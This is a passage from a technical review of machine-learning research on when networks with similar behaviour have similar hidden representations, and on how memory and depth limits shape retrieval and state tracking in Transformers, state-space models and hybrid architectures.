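A network's hidden representations can change in ways that go well beyond stretching while the network still does its task. For a task about items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found weights that arranged the hidden representations in the shape of an elephant and still solved the task perfectly. They also reshaped the activations of a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits, turning those for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, and the network still gave its original label to every training image.

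Dissociation in the other direction needs no special construction. Changing *W*₂ alone changes what the network computes without affecting the hidden layer at all.

These possibilities make comparisons of representations hard to interpret. In simulations, Braun and colleagues moved networks through different weight settings that all solved a task perfectly, then used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's. How well this worked depended mainly on which kind of solution each network had, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. Hidden layers that also encoded task-irrelevant parts of the input predicted other networks' hidden layers well, even when those networks computed a different function.

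### Why both results hold

The disagreement arises only because the two definitions of similarity differ. The hidden layers *h* and *Qh* contain the same information, because multiplying *Qh* by *Q*⁻¹ recovers *h*. Almudévar and Ortega would therefore call the layers similar, even for linear readouts, while Braun and colleagues would call them dissimilar if the layers' tables of inner products differ.

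The papers also use different definitions of functional similarity. Almudévar and Ortega compare what the best available readout could do with each representation, while Braun and colleagues compare what each network outputs. Two networks that share a hidden layer but have different readouts are functionally similar under the first definition and can be functionally different under the second. The actual output is closer to a capability, since a system with a poor readout cannot reliably do the task.

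Some of the solutions Braun and colleagues describe also differ in the information they retain, because one keeps parts of the input that the task doesn't need and another discards them. These networks are dissimilar under both definitions but produce the same outputs on the task, which fits Almudévar and Ortega's result that similarity is sufficient but not necessary for equal usefulness.

### Why noise in the weights restores a link

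Many different hidden layers can serve the same function, so it is puzzling that separately trained networks have similar ones. Braun and colleagues looked for a practical advantage that would favour particular representations.

In the linear network, noise in the input reaches the output through the product *W*₂*W*₁, which *Q* leaves unchanged, so robustness to that noise isn't enough. Accuracy on new data depends on the same product, so it doesn't help either.

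Noise in the weights is different. A disturbance in *W*₂ does more damage when the hidden activations are large, and a disturbance in *W*₁ does more damage when the readout weights are large. For noise of a suitable scale, the expected loss over *P* training examples is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2\right)+\text{constant}$$

where the columns of *X* are the training inputs. Consider a network with one input fixed at 1, one hidden unit and one output. If *W*₁ = *q* and *W*₂ = 1/*q*, the output is always 1, but the sum in brackets is *q*² + 1/*q*². It equals 2 when *q* is 1 and 100.01 when *q* is 10. Weight noise therefore penalises the stretching that the output alone would permit.

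Braun and colleagues prove that the weights with the lowest expected loss determine the table of inner products. Two such networks trained on the same data can differ only by a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer, so they would have a CKA of 1 on that data.

The restored link lets us infer representation from function, but not function from representation. If we swap the "cat" and "dog" labels throughout a training set, the most noise-robust network for the swapped labels has the same hidden geometry as the original, because the swap doesn't change which inputs share a label. But the two networks give opposite answers about cats and dogs.

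The proof covers only two-layer linear networks, but experiments with nonlinear networks are consistent with it. Braun and colleagues trained digit classifiers from small initial weights, then rescaled, duplicated or added hidden units without changing the outputs. When noise was added to the weights, the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals. Training that favours small weights may therefore make networks more similar than they need to be to compute the same function.

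### A near-perfect score with the answer missing

The theorem for exact matches doesn't extend to near matches, as the toy example from the first section shows. Model A represents each input as (10*t*, *a*), where *t* is the topic and *a* is the correct answer, as before. Model B represents it as (10*t*, *n*), where *n* is also +1 or −1 but is noise independent of both the topic and the answer. The models share a topic coordinate of ±10, and each has another coordinate of ±1.

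All the coordinates average zero, so the matrices in the CKA formula need no further centring. Dividing each by the number of inputs gives

$$\frac{1}{N}X^\top X=\frac{1}{N}Y^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{1}{N}Y^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

where *X* and *Y* now hold the activations of models A and B, one row per input. The score is therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{100^2+1^2}}=\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}001}\approx0.9999$$

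The sign of model A's second coordinate gives the answer. No readout of model B, however powerful, can do better than chance, because model B's two coordinates contain no information about the answer. Model A's representation therefore adds one bit of information about the answer to model B's, the maximum for a yes-or-no question.

This can also happen when the topic coordinate is less than ten times as large as the other one. If it is *s* times as large, the CKA is *s*⁴/(*s*⁴ + 1), which is 0.5 when the coordinates are equally large, 0.94 when *s* is 2 and 0.99 when *s* is 3.

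Almudévar and Ortega's continuous score has the same weakness. The shared coordinate accounts for 100 of the 101 units of variance in each representation, so the score is 100/101, or about 0.99, in both directions. Two representations can come within 1% of the theorem's condition and still differ in the only information a task requires.

Some other measures reveal the difference between the two models more clearly. With many inputs, RSA based on straight-line distances is about 0.99, but rank-based RSA falls to 0.8. Nearest-neighbour overlap is only 0.5 if each neighbourhood holds a quarter of the inputs. These lower scores show that the models differ but not whether the difference matters, since both models would be perfect at a task that required only identifying the topic.

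A guarantee for near matches would need a limit on how much the readout magnifies small differences. If the outputs for two representations never differ by more than *L* times the distance between them, then an error of size *e* in the representation changes the output by at most *Le*. In the example, the best prediction of model A's second coordinate from model B is 0, so the error is 1. Model A's readout passes that coordinate through unchanged, so the error in the output is as large as the answer.

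### Missing information and unused information

Now suppose both models have the same hidden state, (10*t*, *a*). Model A's readout returns the second coordinate, which is the answer. Model B's readout gives that coordinate zero weight and returns the sign of the topic instead. Every similarity score is 1, and the two representations contain the same information, but model B is right only half the time.

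The table compares this pair with the earlier ones. The "best possible" column assumes a perfect new readout for each hidden state.

| Hidden states | Existing readouts | CKA | Best possible accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10*t*, *a*) and (*t*, 10*a*) | Both return *a* | 0.02 | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| (10*t*, *a*) and (10*t*, *n*) | Both return the second coordinate | 0.9999 | 100% and 50% | 100% and 50% |
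| (10*t*, *a*) and (10*t*, *a*) | One returns *a*, the other *t* | 1 | 100% and 100% | 100% and 50% |

A model gives the same wrong answers whether its representation lacks the necessary information or its later layers don't use it. Retraining the readout is enough if the information is there but unused, but if it is missing, the earlier layers have to change, because no change to the later layers can recover it.

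When a model fails a task, researchers can often use a probe, which serves as a new readout, to tell whether the representation lacks the information or the model's own readout doesn't use it. If the probe succeeds, the information was there. If it fails, the information may still be there in a form the probe can't use. For example, a linear probe can't compute the product *ta* from *t* and *a*.

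A more powerful readout reduces that problem, but the more computation a readout does, the less its success reveals about the original system. For example, given enough training, a large network could learn to play chess from only the positions of the pieces. Its success would show that the board contains the necessary information, but the ability to play would belong to the network.

### From similar outputs back to similar representations

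The converse question is whether networks that behave alike must have similar representations. For networks with exactly equal outputs, the answer is partly yes. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from an established result about the last representation before the output. A language model gives each possible next token *y* a score *f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*), where *f*(*x*) represents the text so far and *g*(*y*) represents the token. Exponentiating the scores and scaling them to sum to 1 gives the probabilities.

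If two models always give the same probabilities, the score differences between any two tokens must also match. Choose a reference token *y*₀ and as many other tokens as the representation has dimensions. Put the differences *g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀) in the columns of a matrix *L*, and do the same for the other model to get *L*′. Then

$$L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x)=(L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top f'(x)$$

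The two representations are therefore linear transformations of each other. This conclusion requires an invertible *L*, which is possible when the vocabulary is larger than the representation's dimension and the token vectors point in enough different directions. The two models' representations must also have the same number of dimensions.

Nearly equal outputs do not guarantee similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose input vectors form clusters, one for each label, with the clusters in a different order in each model. Lengthening the label vectors pushes the probability of the top label towards 1 in both models, so their outputs converge while their input vectors do not change. In one example, the KL divergence, which measures the difference between probability distributions, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for representations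 that are linear transformations of each other, never rose above 0.001.

They also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations and found a pair with almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. In one model, the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other it lay between cars and horses. The pair shows that models with similar performance can have different representations. It doesn't show this for models with nearly identical outputs, because the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1.

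*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that a stricter comparison of outputs limits how much the representations can differ. This comparison uses the scores before the model turns them into probabilities, so differences among very unlikely labels still count. KL divergence also gives a limit if no probability falls below some *τ*, but that limit contains a factor of 4(ln *τ*)²/*τ*. With 100,000 possible tokens, *τ* can be at most 0.00001, so the factor is at least 50 million.

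The difference matters when one model learns to imitate another. Nielsen and colleagues trained a teacher to recognise bird classes and attributes such as crest colour, then trained students on its class predictions alone. Students that minimised KL divergence got 93% of the classes right, compared with the teacher's 91%. But linear classifiers could recover the attributes from these students' representations only 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the teacher and about 3% by chance. For students that matched the teacher's scores, the figure was 72% to 75%, though both groups were equally good at naming birds. The attributes may still have been present in the KL-trained students' representations in a nonlinear form.

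These results concern the last representation. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the converse to earlier layers. If training fully determines a network's outputs, two training runs give the same intermediate representation up to rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

$$c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L+L^2}$$

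Here *c* and *Δ* are constants that don't depend on the model, and 1 + *L* limits how much the readout stretches or shrinks small distances. If the readout preserves distances exactly, *L* is 0 and so is the error. A readout that has to undo a tenfold stretch, as in the example with *Q*, has an *L* of at least 9, which makes the square root about 10. The theorem avoids Braun and colleagues' counterexamples by restricting the readout. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction is hard to test in practice.

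*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) examines the converse question of whether systems that behave alike share internal structure, for systems that change over time. A transducer is an abstract machine that receives actions, updates a hidden state and produces outputs with certain probabilities. Cifuentes proves that some simple behaviours have implementations with no common structure, even approximately. But when states are vectors and updates are linear, the smallest machine for one behaviour maps onto the smallest machine for a second, provided the two behaviours are close enough and the second needs only finitely many dimensions. The error in this mapping is proportional to the difference in behaviour.

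A predictive transducer is a machine whose hidden state contains no information about the future beyond what past actions and outputs provide. Two such machines can behave almost identically on average and still have very different structures, because a rare sequence of events may lead them to states with different predictions. Cifuentes restores the link between behavior and structure by requiring the predictions to match after every possible history, however unlikely. These theorems apply to trained networks only if the networks contain such machines. Rare histories still matter in state tracking, where two models might agree on nearly all ordinary text but disagree after an unusual series of changes.

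## Limits that architecture sets on retrieval and state tracking

A model processing a long document needs to be able to use a sentence thousands of tokens after reading it. Researchers have proved limits on how much an architecture can store for this purpose and how many steps of computation it can run.

Suppose a Transformer and a state-space model represent every customer record identically. Each reads a file of 10,000 records, and a user then asks for the phone number in record 4,217. The Transformer's cache still has entries for that record, but the state-space model's fixed-size memory has been changed by thousands of later records and may no longer contain the phone number. Comparing the two models on single records would still give a perfect similarity score, because it tests them on only one record at a time.

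In *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) generalise this point. They accept that representations grow more similar with scale, but report that released models with similar representations still differ in retrieval. Their explanation is that, under a fixed computing budget per token, capability depends on the kind of access a model has to earlier input. Some tasks need both a compact state that the model updates at every token and a searchable store of exact items. A hybrid architecture has both, so they conjecture that the field will converge on hybrids.

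### The memory bound

Suppose a text states *N* independent facts of *b* bits each. After reading it, a model has a record of at most *B* bits, and someone then asks for one of the facts at random. The load is the ratio of the information in the facts to the space available:

$$x=\frac{Nb}{B}$$

A record of *B* bits can supply at most *B* bits of information about all the facts together. Because the facts are independent, the amounts it supplies about each one add up to no more than that total:

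$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(V_i;\Sigma)\le I(V_1,\dots,V_N;\Sigma)\le B$$

Here *V*ᵢ is fact number *i* and Σ is the record. The record therefore supplies at most *B*/*N* bits about an average fact. Each fact has *b* bits of uncertainty to begin with, so the average uncertainty that remains is at least

$$b-\frac{B}{N}=b\left(1-\frac{1}{x}\right)$$

A result called Fano's inequality turns this uncertainty into an error rate. Finding out whether the model's guess is right settles at most 1 bit, and if the guess is wrong, at most *b* bits of uncertainty remain. With an error rate of *P*, the total uncertainty can't exceed 1 + *Pb*. It follows that

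$$P\ge 1-\frac{1}{x}-\frac{1}{b}$$

For example, 128 facts of 8 bits each contain 1,024 bits, so a 256-bit record has a load of 4. The record supplies an average of 2 bits per fact and leaves 6 uncertain, so the error rate is at least (6 − 1)/8, or 62.5%. A model that stored 32 facts exactly and guessed the rest would be wrong about 75% of the time, so this simple method comes fairly close to the bound.

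This argument does not depend on the number of parameters, the training or the quality of the representations. It also covers a Transformer whose attention reaches back only a fixed distance, since tokens beyond that distance are no longer in its record. But it assumes that the facts are independent. If the 128 numbers were the first 128 squares, a model could store the rule and get every answer right. The bound also allows perfect recall when the load is 1 or less.

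In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) use a counting argument to derive a similar limit on copying. A state of *B* bits has at most 2^*B* possible values, and each value leads to one output, so the model can copy at most 2^*B* different strings correctly. If the state has ten fewer bits than it needs to distinguish all strings of a given length, the model can copy at most one in 1,024 of them.

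They also prove that a two-layer Transformer can copy very long random strings. It takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same sequence in the input and writes the token that follows it. This works as long as the input contains no repeated sequence of that length.

The limit is often loose for real networks. Jelassi and colleagues note that 1,000 32-bit numbers have room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter hybrid in which one recurrent layer's state holds about 550,000 16-bit numbers, which by the same arithmetic is room for more than 500,000 tokens.

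Trained networks fall far short of such figures. Jelassi and colleagues trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens, mostly letters, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length, while the Transformers' accuracy fell much more gradually. A thousand random letters contain only about 4,700 bits, so the size of the state probably wasn't the obstacle. Transformers also needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn to copy strings of up to 300 tokens. Architecture therefore sets a hard limit on storage and also affects which methods training finds easily.

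### The depth bound

State tracking can be hard even when there is almost nothing to store. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) give the example of tracking five balls through a text of instructions such as "swap ball 1 and 3, swap ball 3 and 5". Five balls have only 120 possible arrangements, which fit in 7 bits. The task is hard because the order of the swaps matters. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two letters and then the last two gives BCA, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

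A Transformer processes all its input tokens in parallel, with the same number of layers whether the input describes ten swaps or ten thousand. Complexity theorists use idealised circuits of simple gates to study what a fixed number of parallel steps can compute.

The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length. These circuits may get wider as the input grows, and each gate can check whether at least *k* of its inputs are on, however many it has. In the class NC¹, each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. This is enough depth to combine a sequence of shuffles, since a circuit can repeatedly combine neighbouring pairs, reducing 1,024 shuffles to one in ten rounds.

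Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Composing shuffles of five objects is NC¹-complete. As *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains, this means that any other state-tracking task in NC¹ can be converted into it. If TC⁰ circuits, which have fixed depth, could compose these shuffles, they could solve everything in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. Nearly all complexity theorists believe the classes differ, but Chen and colleagues noted in July 2026 that nobody had proved it.

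Earlier work had shown that fixed-depth Transformers with realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, as is widely conjectured, no such Transformer can track five shuffled objects at every length. A network with enough layers can still handle any particular length. The memory bound doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

Merrill and colleagues proved that Mamba and similar state-space models are also confined to TC⁰, even though they update their state one token at a time, which seems well suited to this kind of task. In these models the matrix *A*, which controls how the old state changes, multiplies each number in the state separately. Because multiplication gives the same result in any order, the combined effect of many such matrices on the old state doesn't depend on their order, and a circuit of fixed depth can compute it all at once. In experiments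 by Merrill and colleagues, neither Transformers nor state-space models with a fixed number of layers learned to compose the shuffles, while an ordinary recurrent network did so with one layer.

### Recurrent designs that can track shuffles

Some recurrent networks avoid this limit and can still process a sequence in parallel during training. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, explain the necessary change with a simpler problem called parity, which is equivalent to tracking whether a light is on after many presses of a switch. Consider a state of one number that each press updates by

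$$h_t=a\,h_{t-1}+b$$

If *a* is positive or zero, repeated presses move the state steadily towards a limit or infinity. At finite precision, the states after odd and even numbers of presses eventually become indistinguishable. But if *a* is −1, *b* is 1 and the state starts at 0, it alternates between 1 and 0 indefinitely.

For a matrix, the equivalent of *a* is an eigenvalue, the factor by which the matrix stretches or shrinks a particular direction. Grazzi and colleagues proved that a linear recurrent network of finite precision can solve parity for inputs of every length only if some layer has an eigenvalue that is negative or not a real number. Common designs at the time restricted eigenvalues to between 0 and 1. Extending the range down to −1 raised trained versions of Mamba from random guessing to a perfect score on parity.

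Tracking shuffles also requires a matrix that can mix different parts of the state. DeltaNet, a recurrent design, uses

$$A_t=I-\beta_t k_tk_t^\top$$

where *k* is the token's key, a vector of length 1. The matrix multiplies the direction of *k* by 1 − *β* and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. In the original design, *β* lies between 0 and 1. If *k* is (1, −1)/√2, the matrices for *β* = 1 and *β* = 2 are

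$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

When *β* is 1, DeltaNet's update can replace two stored numbers with their average, which destroys the record of which was which. Doubling the range of *β*, so that it can reach 2, lets DeltaNet swap the two numbers instead, which is geometrically a reflection.

One reflection per token is enough if each token describes a single swap, but an arbitrary shuffle of five objects can require four swaps. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) applies several reflections per token, which increases computation in proportion to their number. The researchers trained one-layer networks on sequences of up to 128 shuffles and tested them on up to 512. Five objects required four reflections per token, as theory predicts. When the researchers kept the eigenvalues between 0 and 1, no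 number of reflections was enough to learn even the training lengths.

Two reflections were enough for four objects, although the general theorem calls for three. The 24 shuffles of four objects correspond to the 24 rotations of a cube, each of which can be made from two reflections. The network learned this solution in training, without being given it. One head (a unit of the layer with its own keys and state) had *β* near 2 for both reflections, and three dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variance in its keys.

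These experiments gave the networks the right arrangement after every shuffle. Language models usually learn by predicting the next token, and the text rarely states the full situation at each step. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues therefore wrote the shuffles as Python sessions in which commands rearrange five variables and occasional print statements reveal some of the values (*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, 2026). They trained models of 280 million parameters on sessions of up to 64 commands. DeltaNet with the extended range learned to track the variables and still tracked them in longer sessions with fewer print statements. The Transformer and the original DeltaNet did not learn the task reliably.

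One head in DeltaNet's layer 12 did the state tracking. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers gradually restricted that head to positive eigenvalues, but restricting any other head in the layer the same way had no effect.

State is harder to track in real code because the text does not always show what happened. For example, a program may swap two variables only if a random number is below 0.5. A model must then keep a probability for each possible arrangement and rescale the probabilities when a print statement rules out some arrangements. Rescaling requires division, which a linear update cannot perform. Without rescaling, a random swap followed by a revealing print statement can halve the stored numbers, and 20 such pairs would shrink them to less than a millionth of their original size. Siems and colleagues conclude that linear recurrent networks can be worse than nonlinear ones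 in this setting.

### Tests on small trained networks

Chen and colleagues tested both limits on networks with 0.2 to 1.1 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter model. They wrote down the pass marks and the results that would count against their claims before collecting data.

The retrieval test used a stream of 512 tokens containing up to 128 facts of 8 bits each, and the model had to recall one of them. With 128 facts, a DeltaNet with a state of 64 numbers had an error rate of 0.994, about the same as guessing. Adding one global-attention layer, which can look back at every earlier token, reduced the error rate to 0.060 after the planned amount of training and to 0.000 after twice as much. Adding instead an attention layer limited to the last 32 tokens made little difference.

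The added layer also adds memory because it stores an entry for every token, so the hybrid had a much larger record of the stream than the pure recurrent network did. This fits the theorem that exact recall requires enough memory, but it doesn't show that a hybrid uses a given amount of memory better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the models at equal budget. The experiment also doesn't show that a hybrid beats a Transformer, because it had no working Transformer to compare with. The two-layer Transformer had an error rate of 0.91, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a failure of training.

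The memory bound doesn't explain why the recurrent network failed. At 16 bits per number, a state of 64 numbers holds 1,024 bits, exactly enough for 128 facts of 8 bits each, so the bound permits perfect recall. The measured errors followed the shape of the bound only when Chen and colleagues assumed that each number held about 0.39 bits, a figure they fitted to the data. In three of six runs, the network with 64 numbers did not even learn to recall one fact out of two. The experiment is good evidence that small recurrent networks learn exact recall poorly, but weaker evidence about the theoretical limit.

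Another test showed that a searchable store helps only if the query picks out a single entry. Chen and colleagues gave each key two, four or eight different values and asked for one at random, so that even a perfect memory would be wrong 50%, 75% or 87.5% of the time. The hybrid's error rates were within 2.5 percentage points of these figures. In a sample of ordinary documents, about 87% of name-like keys had no close look-alike among the other keys, compared with 51% of numeric identifiers.

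The state-tracking networks were trained on sequences of up to 40 shuffles of five objects, and to pass they had to reach 90% accuracy on sequences of 256. DeltaNet with only positive eigenvalues stayed at chance even on the training lengths. With the extended eigenvalue range, its accuracy was at least 99.8% when each token was a single swap, but it failed when each token was an arbitrary shuffle. With four reflections per token, the network solved arbitrary shuffles in three of eight runs, so the design can do the task, but training often doesn't find the solution.

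An eight-layer Transformer had perfect accuracy on sequences of 40 swaps but only 0.03 on sequences of 64. In a related finding, *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that Transformers learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length, and that Mamba does so to a lesser extent. An LSTM, an older kind of nonlinear recurrent network, was perfect at every length up to 512, but its training can't easily process a sequence in parallel.

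Contrary to one of their predictions, Chen and colleagues found that the recurrent and attention layers of successful hybrids had less similar representations than those of unsuccessful ones. CKA between the two kinds of layer was 0.993 in networks with random weights and between 0.13 and 0.33 in networks that solved the retrieval task. Two untrained layers that receive the same tokens both preserve the geometry of the input, and training then gives them different roles.

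Of the 19 predictions that Chen and colleagues scored, the results supported 11, partly supported 7 and contradicted 1. They warn that the count depends on how they divided the predictions. When the predictions are grouped into broad claims, the results only partly support the claim about memory and the claim about state tracking.

### A task that needs both abilities

Some tasks require a model to work out where information is stored and then retrieve it. Suppose a program stores a long list of bits, sets five variables to positions in the list, swaps the variables' values many times, and then asks for the bit at the position held by one variable, *a*. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid of recurrent and attention layers can solve this task at every length. The recurrent layers, which need negative eigenvalues, can track the variables, and an attention layer can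 look up the bit. A purely recurrent network with a small enough state can't hold the list, and a Transformer can't track the swaps if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

Chen and colleagues trained networks on a similar task, in which a series of swaps determined which of *N* stored 8-bit values to report. With 16 values and 256 swaps, the hybrid's accuracy was between 0.96 and 0.98 in all three runs. The eight-layer Transformer did not learn the task even at the training lengths.

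One of the three purely recurrent runs solved the same task with an accuracy of 0.995. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since 16 values contain only 128 bits, far fewer than the state can hold. But that run's success means the experiment shows a difference in how reliably training succeeds, not that a purely recurrent network is incapable of the task. With 64 values, the hybrid's worst run (0.71) was still better than the best purely recurrent run (0.65), but both were below the pass mark. A test with more information than the recurrent state could hold would be closer to the case the theorem covers, but Chen and colleagues did not run one.

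### Chain of thought and tools

The depth bound applies to a model that answers immediately. A Transformer that writes intermediate text can record the arrangement of the balls after each swap and use that record to apply the next one. Each new token gives it another pass through all its layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that with *T* intermediate steps, a Transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of *T* gates can.

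For five-object shuffles, a chain of thought with a number of steps proportional to the input length is enough, but Li and colleagues also proved that a number proportional to the logarithm of that length adds no power in their model of low-precision Transformers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly finds that a logarithmic chain adds little and a linear one adds more. A model that writes one line per swap therefore has to generate 10,000 lines to track 10,000 swaps, which takes time and uses space in its cache.

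Chain of thought doesn't restore a fact that a fixed-size state has lost, because the model can write only what it still has. To recover the fact, the model has to reread the document or search it with a tool. The whole system then has a searchable store, which Chen and colleagues count towards *B* in the memory bound. Both remedies fall outside the fixed budget per token that their hypothesis assumes, so the hypothesis is less relevant to current AI agents, which routinely reason at length and search files. Chen and colleagues call this the strongest alternative to their view and haven't compared the options with equal resources.

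*Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (Rawat, Flek and colleagues, 2026) compares Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3, a similar 7-billion-parameter Transformer, on five artificial tasks that combine retrieval and state tracking in different proportions. It tests two versions of each model, one trained to write out its reasoning and one without that training. Reasoning made much more difference than architecture, and neither architecture was better on every task.

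Which reasoning version did better depended on the task. When the models had to follow a chain of collisions between particles, the hybrid had an accuracy of 0.94 and the Transformer 0.49, with 32 particles and 32 collisions. The Transformer did better at looking up and combining many variables in layers of arithmetic, scoring 0.56 to the hybrid's 0.30 at a similar level of difficulty. Some responses failed because they reached the length limit before giving an answer, so a higher limit might change these gaps.

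Rawat and colleagues also included the task with the list of bits and swapped variables, on which hybrids have a proven advantage. The Transformer and the hybrid did about equally well with reasoning, but the Transformer did better without it, scoring 0.43 to 0.53 compared with the hybrid's 0.32 to 0.43. Some setting of the hybrid's weights provably solves the task, but training on ordinary text may not find one.

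Chen and colleagues concede that tracking five interchangeable objects is uncommon in everyday language, and nobody has measured how often real work combines it with exact retrieval. They suggest that long sessions with AI agents may combine the two rarely, but with serious consequences. Even if the proof is correct, a limit that affects one request in a million would matter little to the average user.

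### Why designers are choosing hybrids

Chen and colleagues surveyed 140 architectures released between July 2023 and May 2026, of which 61 were hybrids. The median share of global-attention layers in the hybrids was about one in six, and 57% of the hybrids had a share between one in twelve and one in four. The shares do cluster in that range, but not very strongly. The 57% figure is 3.4 times what an even spread of shares would produce, and only 1.45 times what an even spread on a logarithmic scale would produce.

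Two large models appeared after the survey closed. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight release when Chen and colleagues revised their paper, and 24 of its 93 layers (26%) have global attention. Alibaba had not disclosed the layout of the other model, Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. They predicted that about a quarter of its layers would have global attention, as in the earlier Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 models.

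Serving cost can explain much of this pattern. For a context of a million tokens, the key-value cache takes about 244 GiB in the Transformer Qwen3-32B and 23 GiB in the hybrid Qwen3-Next-80B. Chen and colleagues agree that their survey can't show whether hybrids are more capable or just cheaper to serve.

The best evidence for a gain in capability comes from Merrill and colleagues, who trained Olmo Hybrid on nearly the same recipe as Olmo 3. The hybrid reached the same accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, it scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, while Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Part of that gap comes from a different method of extending the context. With the same method as Olmo 3, the hybrid scored 76.9. Its recurrent layers replaced attention layers limited to the most recent 4,096 tokens, so the comparison shows an advantage over windowed attention. It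 does not show whether a model with full attention in every layer, which would need more compute, would do as well.

A desire for better state tracking probably doesn't explain the spread of hybrids. Merrill and colleagues point out that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 all omit negative eigenvalues. A theorem by Grazzi and colleagues implies that these models' recurrent layers can't by themselves track whether a light switch is on or off over sequences of every length. If state tracking had been the main aim, the designers would have had good reason to allow negative eigenvalues, which Grazzi and colleagues found didn't make training slower or less stable.

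The attention layers that designers keep are better evidence of what a model needs to be capable than the recurrent layers they add. Removing the remaining attention would make the model even cheaper, but would leave it with only a fixed-size state for exact retrieval. Designers most likely use recurrent layers mainly to save money, and keep some attention because retrieval suffers without it.

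## Networks trained to separate representation from behaviour

Researchers have trained many networks with the same architecture, changing only the random starting weights, the training data or an earlier phase of training. Because the architecture is the same, limits on memory and depth can't explain why these networks behave differently. In some experiments, networks matched on familiar inputs but behaved differently on new ones. In others, networks with almost the same accuracy had different representations.

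### Two algorithms for one shuffling task

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas trained Transformers on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. The models had to give the arrangement after every shuffle. A Transformer with enough layers can do this for sequences of a fixed length. Most of the experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. The models consistently learned one of two algorithms.

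Four shuffles change the letters ABC step by step. Swapping the first two letters gives BAC, swapping the last two then gives BCA, swapping the first two again gives CBA, and swapping the last two again gives CAB.

Neither algorithm works step by step. The associative algorithm repeatedly combines neighbouring shuffles, like the logarithmic-depth circuits described earlier, so each layer doubles the number of shuffles covered. The first two swaps together move the first letter to the end, and so do the last two. The next layer combines these two moves into one, which brings the last letter to the front and turns ABC into CAB.

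The parity-associative algorithm first computes parity. Every shuffle is equivalent to an even or an odd number of swaps, and the parity of a whole sequence depends only on how many of its shuffles are odd. Their order doesn't matter, so a few layers can compute the parity of the entire sequence at once. The example has four single swaps, so its parity is even, and the only possible results are ABC, BCA and CAB. The model then finds the correct one by combining neighbouring shuffles layer by layer. With five objects, knowing the parity reduces the possible arrangements from 120 to 60.

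### How the researchers told the algorithms apart

Linear probes for the arrangement gave similar results for both algorithms, with accuracy rising roughly exponentially from layer to layer. Probes for parity could decode it from early layers in models that used the shortcut, but only from the last layer or not at all in the other models.

Li, Guo and Andreas also used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran each model on two sequences that differed only in the first shuffle. During the second run, they replaced the activations at one layer, from the first token up to a chosen position, with those from the first run, and checked whether the model gave the same answer as in the first run.

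In associative models, the part of the sequence that had to be restored grew exponentially with depth, because each layer had carried the effect of the first shuffle further along. Shortcut models showed the same pattern when the two final arrangements had the same parity. When the parities differed, restoring part of the sequence after the early layers recovered only part of the answer. By then the last token already held the parity of the second sequence, so the model tended to choose an arrangement with the wrong parity.

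Shortcut models also had attention heads that attended almost exclusively to odd shuffles. With three objects, the strongest of these heads favoured odd shuffles at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the strongest head in an associative model. These signatures rule out some algorithms, but Li, Guo and Andreas caution that the models' exact mechanisms are probably more complicated than either description.

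### Chance, earlier training and longer sequences

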